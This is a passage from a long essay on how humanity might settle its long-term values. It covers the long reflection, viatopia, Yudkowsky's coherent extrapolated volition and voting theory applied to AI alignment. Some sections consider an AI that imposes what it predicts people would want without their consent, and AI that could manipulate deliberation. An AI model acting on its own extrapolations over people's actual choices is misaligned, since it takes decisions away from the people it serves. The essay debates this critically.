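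Finally, somebody must decide when humanity has reflected enough. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with plenty of time would converge on one answer, and says that lasting disagreement would make him more doubtful that a true answer exists. In that case, he could accept a compromise that devotes part of the universe to art and flourishing and another part to pure bliss. Stocker expects disagreement to last because some genuine goods exclude each other, as the liberty of Athens and the discipline of Sparta did. If he is right, a period of reflection that required unanimity would never end.

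The economist Robin Hanson fears this outcome. In excerpts reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that people would grow used to a static world, and that any small group could veto an end to the reflection if ending it required a strong consensus. A lower threshold risks ending the reflection too soon. In the two-group example, A could end it on the first day under majority rule, while B could prolong it indefinitely if ending it took 75% of the vote.

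### Viatopia and a convention that can be extended

If nobody can specify in advance how long the reflection should last or how it should end, it may be better to aim for a society that can work this out. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill calls such a society a viatopia. It is heading for a future close to the best one possible, though it is not yet ideal itself, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. The long reflection is one version, and there may be others.

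MacAskill rejects planning for an ideal end state, because past utopias look dreadful to later generations. He also thinks that solving urgent problems one at a time is not enough, since a society can't use that approach to decide whether to speed AI up for its medical benefits or slow it down to gain wisdom. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill extends the idea to societies, whose primary goods might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe.

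MacAskill adds to the list keeping options open and having institutions stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. These two can conflict, because the better protected institutions are, the harder they are to replace if they turn out to be bad. The list also does not settle who should hold power and when to make the major decisions, which *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* names as key questions. Viatopia is therefore a target for a procedure that somebody still has to design.

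MacAskill also gives a numerical definition: a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib use their example of a small group seizing power to challenge this threshold. A successful seizure would just reach it, while the safe democracy, at 45% of the best outcome's value, falls just short. Someone who maximised the chance of reaching viatopia would therefore choose the seizure, although its expected value is far lower. The definition does not require maximising that chance. MacAskill could use the threshold to describe a good destination and still compare routes by their expected value, which would favour the democracy, but then the threshold would not affect the choice.

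MacAskill has also suggested a way to reach a long delay without asking anyone to agree to one at the start. Governments would call a global constitutional convention for a limited time and extend it whenever the delegates discovered more questions they needed to settle. Delegates might set aside a year to divide up star systems, for example, then realise they first had to decide whether digital minds can own property. Participants would have to make only a small concession for each extension, and they would already have seen the reason for it.

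MacAskill's *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (2026) proposes a convention that would begin when AI progress crossed a specific threshold that outsiders could verify. Its agenda would include investment in safety, the ownership of new resources, the protection of democracy and possible rights for digital beings. MacAskill wants governments ready to act because the period before one country gains an irreversible lead could be brief. If AI progress continues while delegates talk, the leading country gets stronger each time the talks are extended and has less reason to agree to another extension.

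The leader could promise to share power later, but others would need a reason to believe it. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, knew of no work on exactly this problem. He suggests that the leading company might build the commitment into its AI and let other countries inspect it, though he grants that the engineering would probably be hard.

### Thinking slowly without losing influence

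Christiano proposes separating deliberation from competition, so that a group can take its time without falling behind. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, would each have an AI system that competed for them while they deliberated, by earning money, guarding against attack and keeping their options open. Once they had made up their minds, they would tell their systems how to use what the systems had gained. Alice and Bob could instead agree to stop competing until they knew what they wanted, but they would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, since growth or conquest could put one of them ahead.

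In the two-group example, suppose B stops to think for 50 years while A keeps doubling its resources every ten. B's share falls from 30% to 1.3%, and its utility from 0.30 to 0.013, while A's utility rises only from 0.84 to 0.99. If an AI system instead grew B's holdings at the same rate as A's, the shares would stay at 70% and 30% however long B took.

This requires AI that is loyal and about equally capable on both sides. If B's system had aims of its own, or was worse at acquiring resources, B would still fall behind. Persuasion is harder to deal with, because people need to talk to others to think well, but a rival can use the same conversations to manipulate them. An AI guard that blocked manipulative arguments would have to judge which ones were manipulative, and one that blocked all outside arguments would cut its owner off from people who could correct their mistakes. Christiano also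 worries that people will use AI to bind themselves permanently to views they have hardly examined, and he would consider restricting some of these commitments even when people want to make them.

Competition may also help people think. Christiano calls it a sanity check that he would be nervous to lose. Dai suspects that good habits of reasoning spread largely because societies without them lost wars or fell behind economically, and that people argue carefully partly to impress others. Without those pressures, the habits might decay, with nothing to restore them. Christiano estimates that failures of deliberation will reduce the future's potential value by about a fifth, while Dai thinks the loss is probably more than half. Both figures are guesses, and no society has tried such a long period of reflection.

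People who take a long time to reflect would be at the greatest disadvantage in space. If star systems go to whoever arrives first, AI systems acting for undecided owners would have to launch before their owners finish thinking. Christiano expects countries to coordinate before such a race happens, but he is unsure that they would pause for the decade or more that unaided humans might need. Waiting also rules out some deals, because rivals may be willing to share only while nobody knows who will end up ahead.

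### Whether the enforcers have already chosen

Hanson thinks a ban on irreversible change would restrict much more than its supporters expect. Many small choices are correlated across people and over time, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war, and he says that such control would deserve the name "world government".

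Ord considers this a straw man, because he and MacAskill would delay only radical technologies and choices. A commenter on Hanson's article likewise separates changes that are very hard to reverse from those that are irreversible in principle. Another replies that perhaps everything except extinction could in principle be reversed with enough effort and coordination. Some authority would therefore have to decide how hard to reverse a change must be before it is delayed.

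Those rulings would already express values. An authority that forbade life-extending treatments until humanity had decided whether it wanted an ageless society would rank caution above the lives of people growing old. Stocker points out that over 10,000 years, some 500 generations would have to give up benefits for the sake of distant descendants. Supporters can answer that the ranking is temporary and that nearly everyone values safety and open options whatever else they want, but that answer works only if later generations remain free to disagree.

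The regime might also shape what they come to want. Aristotle lived in a society that depended on slaves, and Stocker suggests that philosophers in a long reflection could end up defending whatever their society depended on. Lukas Gloor, commenting on *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, adds that people often build their moral commitments around emergencies, and a safe world would have few emergencies. Any procedure takes place in a society with such biases. But an authority that can stop all its rivals has an unusual opportunity to make its biases permanent, so it matters a great deal whether citizens can remove the people who run it.

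### Growth and stagnation

Goldstein and Salib argue that a liberal society could not stay unchanged for long, because markets produce growth, which brings radical change. If output grows 3% a year, it is about 370 times larger after 200 years. To prepare for such a change, a 200-year reflection would first have to block it, which might mean banning AI development and space settlement. They add that liberal societies have already been reflecting for centuries, through public argument, elections and markets. Advocates of a long reflection must therefore say what new process they are proposing.

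The figure of 370 shows how much could change, but not that any of the changes would be irreversible. A society could become vastly richer and still leave other star systems alone. Ord also accepts that the reflection would continue a process already under way. He would add a delay to a few technologies, and Goldstein and Salib are right that this means overriding some markets. Their argument is weaker over the longer periods, because growth on one planet has to slow eventually whatever anyone decides. Even growth of 0.5% a year for 10,000 years would multiply output by more than a billion trillion.

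If growth did stop, *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* predicts that people would reason worse, because false beliefs lead to losses in war and trade, and because habits learned in engineering carry over into ethics. Without growth, one person can gain only at another's expense, so people would use moral arguments to claim a larger share. The essay's example is Japan under *sakoku*, a policy of near-isolation that lasted from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth and, in the author's view, produced no great advance. One country whose hereditary rulers censored dissent is weak evidence about a free and peaceful world. Competition also has a poor record of correcting moral errors, since slave-owning societies won many wars.

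Much of this objection wouldn't apply to a world that kept growing and experimenting while it delayed a few technologies. Such a world might never need a separate phase for reflection. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whom Aldred quotes, suggests that reflection could continue into the deep future and address new questions as they arise.

### Whether AI could shorten the wait

Most of the enforcement problem comes from the length of the delay, and Stocker considers whether computers could shorten it. He cites an estimate that all the humans who ever lived have together performed about 10³⁶ mental operations, while a planet-sized computer could perform about 10⁴² per second. Such a computer could match all of humanity's thinking to date in a millionth of a second. If moral progress requires only more thinking, a few days would be ample.

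But somebody would have to build the computer first, and rivals could still race each other in the meantime. A machine that reasoned better than any human is also one of the things Ord wants to delay. He pictured the reflection happening before superintelligence, aided by safer and narrower tools such as programs that prove theorems. MacAskill gives AI a larger role. In 2018 he suggested that AI systems could produce moral arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while people made the judgements and handed that task to AI gradually, if at all. He thought it would be reckless to tell an AI to find out what is right and then do it.

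If people keep the final say, the process can move only as fast as they do. Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if an AI's verdict differed greatly from what people believed. Society could force everyone to obey the verdict, or it could let the AI argue its case in public like anyone else, but the AI might then persuade very few people.

Suppose the AI finishes in a day and the public spends 30 years questioning it. With the same 20 states as before, the chance that all of them keep the ban for that long is about 94%, compared with 14% for 1,000 years. Faster reflection could therefore remove most of the difficulty of enforcing the ban. But humanity would have to build the AI safely before finishing its own reflection, and then judge the AI's conclusions while able to follow only a tiny part of the reasoning behind them.

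## Having AI work out what people would want

An AI might be able to predict where people's reflection would lead, so nobody would have to wait for them to finish. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed giving a superintelligence the goal of working out what humanity would want if people were wiser, and acting on that. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on AI alignment. He worried that the builders of a superintelligence would program their own moral principles into it, get some of them wrong, and leave everyone stuck with the mistakes. He wanted the programmers to have no more say than anyone else.

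### From wishes to extrapolated wishes

Yudkowsky explains the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this kind of want Fred's volition. Extrapolating it means predicting what Fred would want if he were different in certain ways.

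The system starts by modeling the mind of every living human in as much detail as it needs. Whether animals or future people should also count is a separate dispute. It then works out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Extra knowledge corrects mistakes like Fred's. Faster thought improves plans. For example, someone who means to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way after another week of thinking.

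The third change alters character. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, although he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so the system leaves it out of his volition. The fourth change is social, because people form their values by influencing each other. The system therefore has to model those influences as well as each mind.

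The further the system extrapolates, the less its answer resembles anything the person would say today. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance". The person would accept a short-distance conclusion as soon as someone explained it, would need years of education to accept a medium-distance one, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. An extrapolation can also have "spread", when the system can't predict what the person would want, or "muddle", when the person's wishes contradict each other.

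### When wishes agree and when they conflict

Extrapolated wishes cohere when many people strongly share them, with little spread or muddle, and few people strongly object. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also requires more agreement for the AI to make something specific happen than to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. The AI should not fill the world with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

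Where people's wishes conflict, the AI leaves the matter open. Yudkowsky gives an example in a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. Nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips by a superintelligence, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and let people choose their own toppings. If it finds no coherent wishes at all, it should shut down safely rather than guess.

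The proposal can therefore do some good even if people agree about very little. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity would want only "emergency first aid" from such a system and would prefer to decide the rest of its future itself. First aid would also need less accurate predictions. An AI might be 99% sure that between 78% and 82% of people would support some measure without being able to predict how any particular person would vote.

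First aid would not settle how to divide the resources in the two-group example. If reflection changes nobody's utility, members of A still want *t* = 1 and members of B want *t* = 0. They agree only that nothing should go to waste. Taking account of how strongly people feel doesn't settle the division either. If A's share rises from 0.81 to 1, each of A's 70 members gains 0.1, or 7 in total, and each of B's 30 members loses 0.19, or 5.7 in total. The gain and loss are close, so the AI would leave *t* open, and someone would have to divide the resources by another procedure.

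Two days after writing down these rules for weighing wishes, Yudkowsky decided that they should not bind the AI's first program. He wanted that program to be only a starting point, to be replaced by whatever humanity's extrapolated volition called for, which might be another AI, a legislature or a constitution. He preferred to let a large enough majority rewrite everything, because the programmers' mistakes would be hard to remove if every change needed a compromise. He admitted this is dangerous for minorities. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after reflection, they could vote to exclude the other 20%. He still refused to write in a bill of rights, because he thought he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong.

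### Checking the result

Since the programmers might make a mistake, Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who looks at the predicted future and answers yes or no before the AI starts. But a good future might horrify the judge. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have vetoed it because of interracial marriage. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines that the ancient Greeks built the system. If they looked at the result, they would be appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle, and tempted to change it. But if they refused on principle to look, they could miss a programming error that would destroy them.

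Arbital also describes a check against a selfish majority. The system would extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors and use them to accept or reject the result for humanity as a whole. After a rejection, the system would try again, leaving out any part of anyone's volition that would ignore everybody else if it had the power to. A second rejection would end the attempt. This check gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

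The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized these questions in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls this general approach indirect normativity. The builders specify a way of finding values and leave the AI to find them. Bostrom thinks this could give people less reason to fight over who controls the AI. He imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist, who would hate each other's utopia and dislike any compromise. Each believes that unbiased and well-informed people would agree with him, so both could agree to follow humanity's extrapolated volition. At least one of them must be wrong about that, and he might abandon the agreement once he learns the result.

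Bostrom also considers telling the AI to do whatever is morally right. Nobody would then need to decide whose wishes count and how to combine them. But this works only if moral questions have answers, and acting on those answers might be terrible for humans. If hedonism is true, the AI might convert all available matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure. He therefore suggests a third option, in which the AI does what humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer among the actions that are morally permissible.

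Yudkowsky now thinks that nobody should try to build his design any time soon. He explains on Arbital that it is too complicated for a first superintelligence, partly because phrases such as "know more" are hard to define without making value judgements. He would start with an AI that performs limited tasks, and its builders could agree in advance to attempt extrapolated volition later. In MIRI's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argues that the goal is too complicated to teach an AI on the first try. A critic, Thomas Cederborg, showed that one way of combining people's wishes could give enormous power to anyone who wanted to hurt others. Yudkowsky then added a note to the Arbital page in 2023, saying that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't attempt the project at all, even with a long time to think.

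### Whether reflection leads to agreement

Even if an AI could work out perfectly what people would value after reflection, it would have little to act on unless those values were similar. Many supporters of assemblies and of a long reflection also hope that people's values will converge, although both procedures could end in a vote or a compromise.

Much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. Two people may differ about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements come from reasoning errors that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Philosophers' long failure to agree may also mean little, because the human brain may be badly suited to philosophy. Bostrom suggests that even the most celebrated philosophers are barely capable of it. AI could simulate each person reflecting billions of times, with each reflection lasting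 millions of years.

Yudkowsky adds that hatreds should cancel out across a population, while goodwill should accumulate. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well, so their wishes reinforce each other.

The best reason to expect convergence would be something in the world that leads every mind to the same values. For example, pleasure might be good in a way that anyone who feels it can recognise. Humans would then tend to agree because they would be recognising the same fact, and aliens and AI systems that could feel pleasure might agree with them.

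MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, doubt that present agreement is good evidence that people's values will converge, for three reasons. First, the shared support for health and wealth may not last once people can design minds. Second, people today have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon church, for example, practised polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Third, people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views have had little chance to diverge. Similarly, two walkers who set off from the same spot are close together after ten metres whatever directions they take, but even a small difference in direction leaves them far apart after a hundred miles. Future people could diverge further by redesigning their own minds or choosing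 AI advisers with different outlooks.

Past moral progress seems to offer better evidence, but people judge history by their present values, so almost any change that led to those values would look like progress. Slavery is now illegal almost everywhere, and even most dictatorships pretend to be democracies. The World Values Survey, which compares attitudes across countries, finds a shift towards secular values and self-expression as societies industrialise. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest explanations for such changes that don't involve finding the truth. Liberal countries may have happened to win the major wars, liberal values may suit industrial economies, or trade may reward conformity. None of these would guarantee further progress after AGI, when human labour may have no economic value.

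The most persuasive example from sceptics of moral convergence concerns victims who can't protest. Women and enslaved people won rights partly by organising and demanding them. Chickens can't do that, and factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, now kill more than 70 billion land animals a year. Engineers could also design digital minds that never complain. Still, many abolitionists had nothing to gain from ending slavery, which suggests that moral arguments helped end it. The historical record is compatible with convergence, but it would probably look much the same if values were not converging.

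MacAskill and Moorhouse then argue that convergence is doubtful whatever the nature of morality. If moral realism is true, moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and reflection may well lead people to the same beliefs. But answers that don't depend on human preferences could seem strange or even repellent, and people might refuse to act on them. Someone buying her partner a birthday present may suspect that after years of ethical reflection she would conclude she should spend the money on strangers, but she will probably buy the present anyway.

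Extrapolated volition changes this problem, because the AI follows people's idealised selves and doesn't have to persuade their actual ones. The AI can act on the truth even while people object, as long as it would move them once they fully understood it, but will ignore it if it wouldn't move even their idealised selves.

Anti-realists deny that there are such independent answers. On the simplest version of this view, "better" just means "preferred by me", so values could converge on the right answer only if everybody adopted my preferences. On a more sophisticated version, it means "preferred by an idealised version of me". Everyone might then converge if there were one correct way of idealising a person. But people who doubt that there are objective moral facts have little reason to believe in an objectively correct way of idealising, and if each person chooses their own, they will probably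 arrive at different values.

Agreement on a moral theory would not be enough either. Two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted the greatest total happiness, would still have to agree on what kinds of brain or computer produce happiness most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. Suppose twenty such questions remain open, and the two have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each. Their chance of agreeing on all twenty is then 12%. If the chance for each question is 99%, the chance of full agreement rises to 82%. These numbers are illustrative, and a few deep principles might settle most of the questions at once, which would make full agreement much more likely.

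Science has a way of reducing disagreement that ethics seems to lack. *AGI Ruin* points out that false beliefs lead to failed predictions, while nothing similar corrects mistaken goals. It adds that many different sets of goals remain stable when their owner reflects on them. Yudkowsky was writing about AI systems, but anti-realists can say the same of people. Realists would have to explain what corrects moral beliefs the way failed predictions correct scientific ones.

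How much this matters depends on how close the agreement needs to be. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a narrow range of futures comes near the best possible one, so even small differences in values would forfeit most of what could be achieved. They therefore doubt the common view that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AI. They think that either almost nobody converges, or there is a truth that many kinds of mind would converge on. If a wider range of futures comes near the best, shared human psychology may be enough. It is a better basis for agreeing to prevent torture than for agreeing on what to build in a billion galaxies.

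Researchers could also test for convergence before relying on it. They could have differently trained AI systems use many methods to work out what people from many cultures would want, then check whether the results agree.

### Whether there is a single idealised self

Even one person's reflection might have no single result. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), examines the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of that person would value. He had treated this as his best guess about the nature of value, but he finds three problems with it, which he calls indeterminacy, circularity and passivity.

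Indeterminacy arises because there are many ways to idealise someone, and they may lead to different answers. Imagine a woman who is unsure whether wild nature has value in itself. If she lives in forests for ten years and then reads about how much wild animals suffer, she might want humanity to leave other planets untouched. If she does these things in the opposite order, she might want a universe without wild animals. She could reach either view without getting any facts wrong. Ten arguments can be heard in more than 3.6 million orders, and the designers must also decide how long she reflects, whom she talks to and whether she may alter her own brain.

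If nearly all these paths led to the same values, the choice between them would hardly matter. If they don't, there are facts about what she would want after each process, but no further fact about what she would want on reflection. An AI's designers would then have to pick a process, and could pick one because they liked its result while claiming to be neutral. Yudkowsky saw this danger and suggested letting programmers try no more than about three definitions of extrapolated volition, so that they couldn't keep going until one suited them.

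A person who chooses the process for working out what they would want might choose badly. Their wiser self would choose better, but identifying that wiser self already requires a process. Yudkowsky proposes dealing with this circularity in steps. The AI first works out how the person would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then how that slightly wiser version would improve the definition, and so on. Different starting points might still lead to different final definitions, which he was willing to accept as long as the outcomes were good. That is reasonable if the outcomes differ only in detail, but if one fills the galaxies with blissful minds and another turns them into nature reserves, the choice of starting point largely determines the future.

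Anti-realists, who think that values come from attitudes, also have to explain why idealising those attitudes improves anything. Realists can say that better-informed judgements deserve more trust for the same reason a calibrated thermometer does, because there is a fact to get right that doesn't depend on the reading. If the temperature were whatever the thermometer showed, calibration would be pointless. One reason for anti-realists to idealise, suggested by Fred's case, is that people want their choices to rest on true beliefs. That justifies giving Fred the facts about the boxes, but it is a weaker reason for changing his character.

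Carlsmith concludes that idealised values can't provide an authoritative standard unless some strong empirical assumptions hold. The third problem, passivity, would remain even if every process of idealisation produced the same values. A person who treats her values as something to look up in a prediction of her future self leaves out her own part in deciding who to become. She decides how much authority her hypothetical selves have over her.

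### Prediction and consent

Even if a man knows that his neighbour would sell her car for $5,000, he has no right to take it and leave the money on her doorstep. Her right to decide doesn't depend on whether he can predict her decision. Heidari and Mohseni apply the same principle to communities in their argument about elections. On this view, an AI that correctly worked out what humanity would choose, and then imposed it, would take the choice away from humanity.

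Acting on extrapolated wishes also carries practical risks. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that social arrangements work only while the people involved accept them. If AI bypasses public deliberation on important decisions, people may resist or withdraw until the arrangement collapses. Predictions can also change what they predict, as when an election forecast affects who votes. An AI that acted on people's extrapolated wishes would shape the people whose future wishes it was trying to predict. Yudkowsky recognised this feedback loop in 2004 but had not worked out how to avoid it.

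He also agreed that the AI's conclusions would have no moral authority, and said he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match them. He didn't want the AI to explain its reasoning, because people might stop developing their own philosophies and just ask the AI what they would eventually think. He wanted it to help quietly until people were wise enough to vote on such matters directly.

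Defenders of prediction can point to medicine, where doctors treat an unconscious patient according to what she would want rather than let her die because she can't consent. If humanity faced a disaster that it couldn't understand in time, an AI might be justified in preventing it on the same grounds. But doctors have to ask the patient once she wakes up, and on most questions about long-term values, people are able to answer and there is time to ask them.

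People could also vote to authorise the AI in advance. Its authority would then come from the vote rather than from the accuracy of its predictions. As with an assembly, that authority would not cover later generations unless they could withdraw it, and they may be unable to recall an AI that has already settled other galaxies.

In a halfway design, AI predicts, proposes and argues while people decide. This is close to the role MacAskill suggested for AI in the long reflection. Heidari and Mohseni describe such an arrangement for choosing research priorities. People set the standards for judging the AI's proposals, adopt a proposal only for reasons they can state, and keep real power to reject it. If they override the AI, they must do so openly so that others can challenge them. Heidari and Mohseni accept that human judgement can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests, and would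 leave many routine choices to AI.

An AI asked about long-term values might report that most people's extrapolated selves reject the ownership of digital minds, and give the arguments that changed their views. An assembly could then question the AI, consult rival systems and vote. People would have a chance to notice a wrong extrapolation before anyone acted on it, and a later vote could reverse a decision that was not yet permanent.

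People may still be unable to follow the AI's reasons. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this difficulty to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The AI could also persuade people too easily, so the public would need the same protections as an assembly, such as a long delay before the final vote.

Yudkowsky's distinction between preventing and promoting could be useful here. If an AI predicted that people would deeply regret an irreversible step, that could be enough to postpone it while they examined the reasons. Any positive plan would need their actual agreement. In the two-group example, the AI could delay a vote by A to take everything and tell A's members that, on reflection, most of them would be content with 81%. The members would still have to decide whether to give up the rest.

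## Votes, lotteries and who is counted

Even well-informed people still have to reach a decision, and large groups usually do so by voting. A vote doesn't require people to agree about ethics, it takes a day instead of centuries, and anyone can check the count. It needs a rule for turning ballots into a decision and a list of who may vote. Changing the rule or the list can change the result even if nobody's views change.

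### Majorities that go in circles

Suppose three equally large blocs vote on what to do with other star systems. Settlers want whoever reaches a system first to keep it. Egalitarians want equal shares for everyone alive, and would rather nobody owned the systems than have a few people own them. Conservationists want a nature reserve. Their second choice is first come, first served, because it might leave many systems unclaimed, whereas equal shares would give every system an owner.

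| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | First come | Equal shares | Reserve |
| Egalitarians | Equal shares | Reserve | First come |
| Conservationists | Reserve | First come | Equal shares |

Two blocs out of three prefer first come to equal shares, two prefer equal shares to a reserve, and two prefer a reserve to first come. This is a Condorcet cycle, so whichever option wins, two-thirds of the voters would have preferred one of the others. If voters choose between two options and then between the winner and the third, the chair can get any result by setting the order. A chair who wants the reserve, for example, would start with first come against equal shares. First come would win that vote and then lose to the reserve. Unlike most parliamentary decisions, which can be reopened after the next election, this one would be hard to reopen once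 the ships had left.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when voters rank three or more options, the only rules for combining their rankings that meet four conditions are dictatorships, where one person's preferences prevail whatever the others want. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists the conditions. The rule must work for any rankings the voters submit, and it must produce a complete and consistent ranking for the group. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group must too. The group's ranking of X against Y may depend only on how individuals rank those two, whatever they think of Z.

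Voting theorists generally avoid dictators and vetoes by relaxing the last condition, which they can do in many ways. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and options A, B and C, in which three respected methods elect different options. The Borda count, which awards 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, elects B.

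Arrow's theorem therefore rules out a neutral formula that turns any set of rankings into the will of humanity, unaffected by what else is on the ballot. Even an AI that had perfectly extrapolated everyone's wishes would face this obstacle, because the proof doesn't assume that anyone lacks information. But majority rule meets all the theorem's conditions when there are only two options. With more than two, it still avoids cycles if the options lie along a line and each voter prefers options nearer to a favourite point. The theorem applies only to rankings, so a rule can also avoid it by using how strongly people feel, provided somebody can compare one person's feelings with another's.

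Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule can elect any of three or more options, doesn't use chance and isn't a dictatorship, some voter will sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three people who rate something from 0 to 10. Two of them give it 6, while the third thinks it deserves 3. The average of the honest ratings is 5, but the third person can pull it down to 4 by answering 0. If the group uses the median, the result is 6 either way, so the third person has no reason to lie.

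The theorem doesn't show that lying will be common or that it will usually help the voter. Voters have to guess how others will vote, and a lie based on a wrong guess can backfire. But AI forecasts could make those guesses much more accurate, so designers of a procedure that depends on people's sincere moral judgements should not assume that ballots express them. Choosing the median protects against strategic voting only when the options lie along a line, and the options in many questions about long-term values don't. Rules that use chance are another way to address the problem.

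### What voting does to the two groups

In the two-group example, the options do lie along a line, from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1. There is no cycle and nobody gains by lying. A's 70 voters choose *t* = 1, which gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0. The median proposal is also 1. Counting strength of feeling doesn't change the result, because A's total gain from the last fifth of the resources slightly exceeds B's total loss. B loses completely because A outnumbers it, not because of Arrow's theorem.

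A random ballot gives B a chance of winning. Everyone writes down a choice, an official draws one ballot, and the group adopts the choice on it. Voters have no reason to lie, since a ballot matters only if the official draws it. A gets everything with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, so their expected utilities are 0.7 and 0.3.

But both groups could do better by agreeing on a split, because A has diminishing returns. A guaranteed 49% gives A a utility of √0.49 = 0.7, the same as a 70% chance of everything, and gives B 0.51 instead of 0.3.

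| Procedure | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 1 | 0 |
| Random ballot (expected) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Certain split, *t* = 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Certain split, *t* = 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

Any guaranteed split from 0.49 to 0.70 leaves at least one group better off than the lottery does, and neither worse off. Voting gives the groups no way to find these splits or choose among them.

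Drawing a separate ballot for each of a billion galaxies would come very close to the 70% split in the last row, because the luck would average out. With a single draw, neither group receives its expected utility, because one gets everything and the other gets nothing. A cult with 1% of the voters would have a 1% chance of owning the universe, and anyone who could rig the draw would be certain to own it.

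### Voting rules inside AI systems

AI developers already combine conflicting judgements about values, often without choosing a voting rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots, people pick the better of two answers. The developer trains a reward model to score answers so that the scores predict these choices, then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. Conitzer and colleagues argue that when raters disagree, this method combines their preferences in an opaque way. They suggest having several people rank the same answers and combining the rankings by an explicit rule, or predicting how a representative population would vote.

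The standard method resembles a voting rule called the Borda count. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report that a fully flexible reward model with unlimited data would rank answers by their Borda scores. An answer's score here is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. An answer that most people find acceptable can therefore outrank one that a majority prefers to it, a result some would call a compromise and others bland.

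Adding an option can also easily change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer a nature reserve to a galaxy of blissful minds. Somebody adds a second version of the galaxy, which everyone considers slightly worse than the first. The original galaxy now wins by 140 points to 120, although 60 people still prefer the reserve. Reward models have the same weakness, and chatbots often produce near-identical answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours. This requires a definition of closeness, and whether two utopias are versions of the same one is partly a moral question.

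Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that, at least in a simplified model, a reward model can score one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. This can happen because the reward model has to score every answer with the same formula, and the formula that best fits all the comparisons together may get some of them backwards. No standard voting rule has this defect. A developer who chose an excellent rule would therefore still need to check that the trained system followed it.

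Comparisons also don't measure how much people care. If each person compares two options once, a population in which everyone is indifferent gives the same results as one split evenly between two passionate camps. Under fairly mild assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons is enough to distinguish these populations. A referendum with one yes-or-no question about long-term values would collect no more information than a single comparison.

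Some recent methods replace the single score with a lottery. A maximal lottery sets each option's probability so that no other option or mixture of options would beat the lottery on average in a majority vote. For the three blocs arguing over the stars, it gives each option a one-third chance. Halpern and colleagues report that, in a standard model of how people make comparisons, no rule that uses only one comparison per person can guarantee a noticeably smaller worst-case loss of total welfare than the maximal lottery. But if one option beats every other head to head, the maximal lottery picks it for certain, so A would still take everything in the two-group example.

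A 2025 method by Halpern and others is closer to the random ballot in how it treats minorities. It trains a small mixture of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the division of opinion among the raters. If 30% of raters prefer one answer to another, roughly 30% of the mixture scores that answer higher. The method suits a chatbot, which can reflect each group's views in some of its millions of answers, much better than it suits a single irreversible choice. Conitzer and colleagues also consider building separate AI systems for groups that disagree, but they warn that systems with competing goals could come into conflict.

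### Whether the majority is likely to be right

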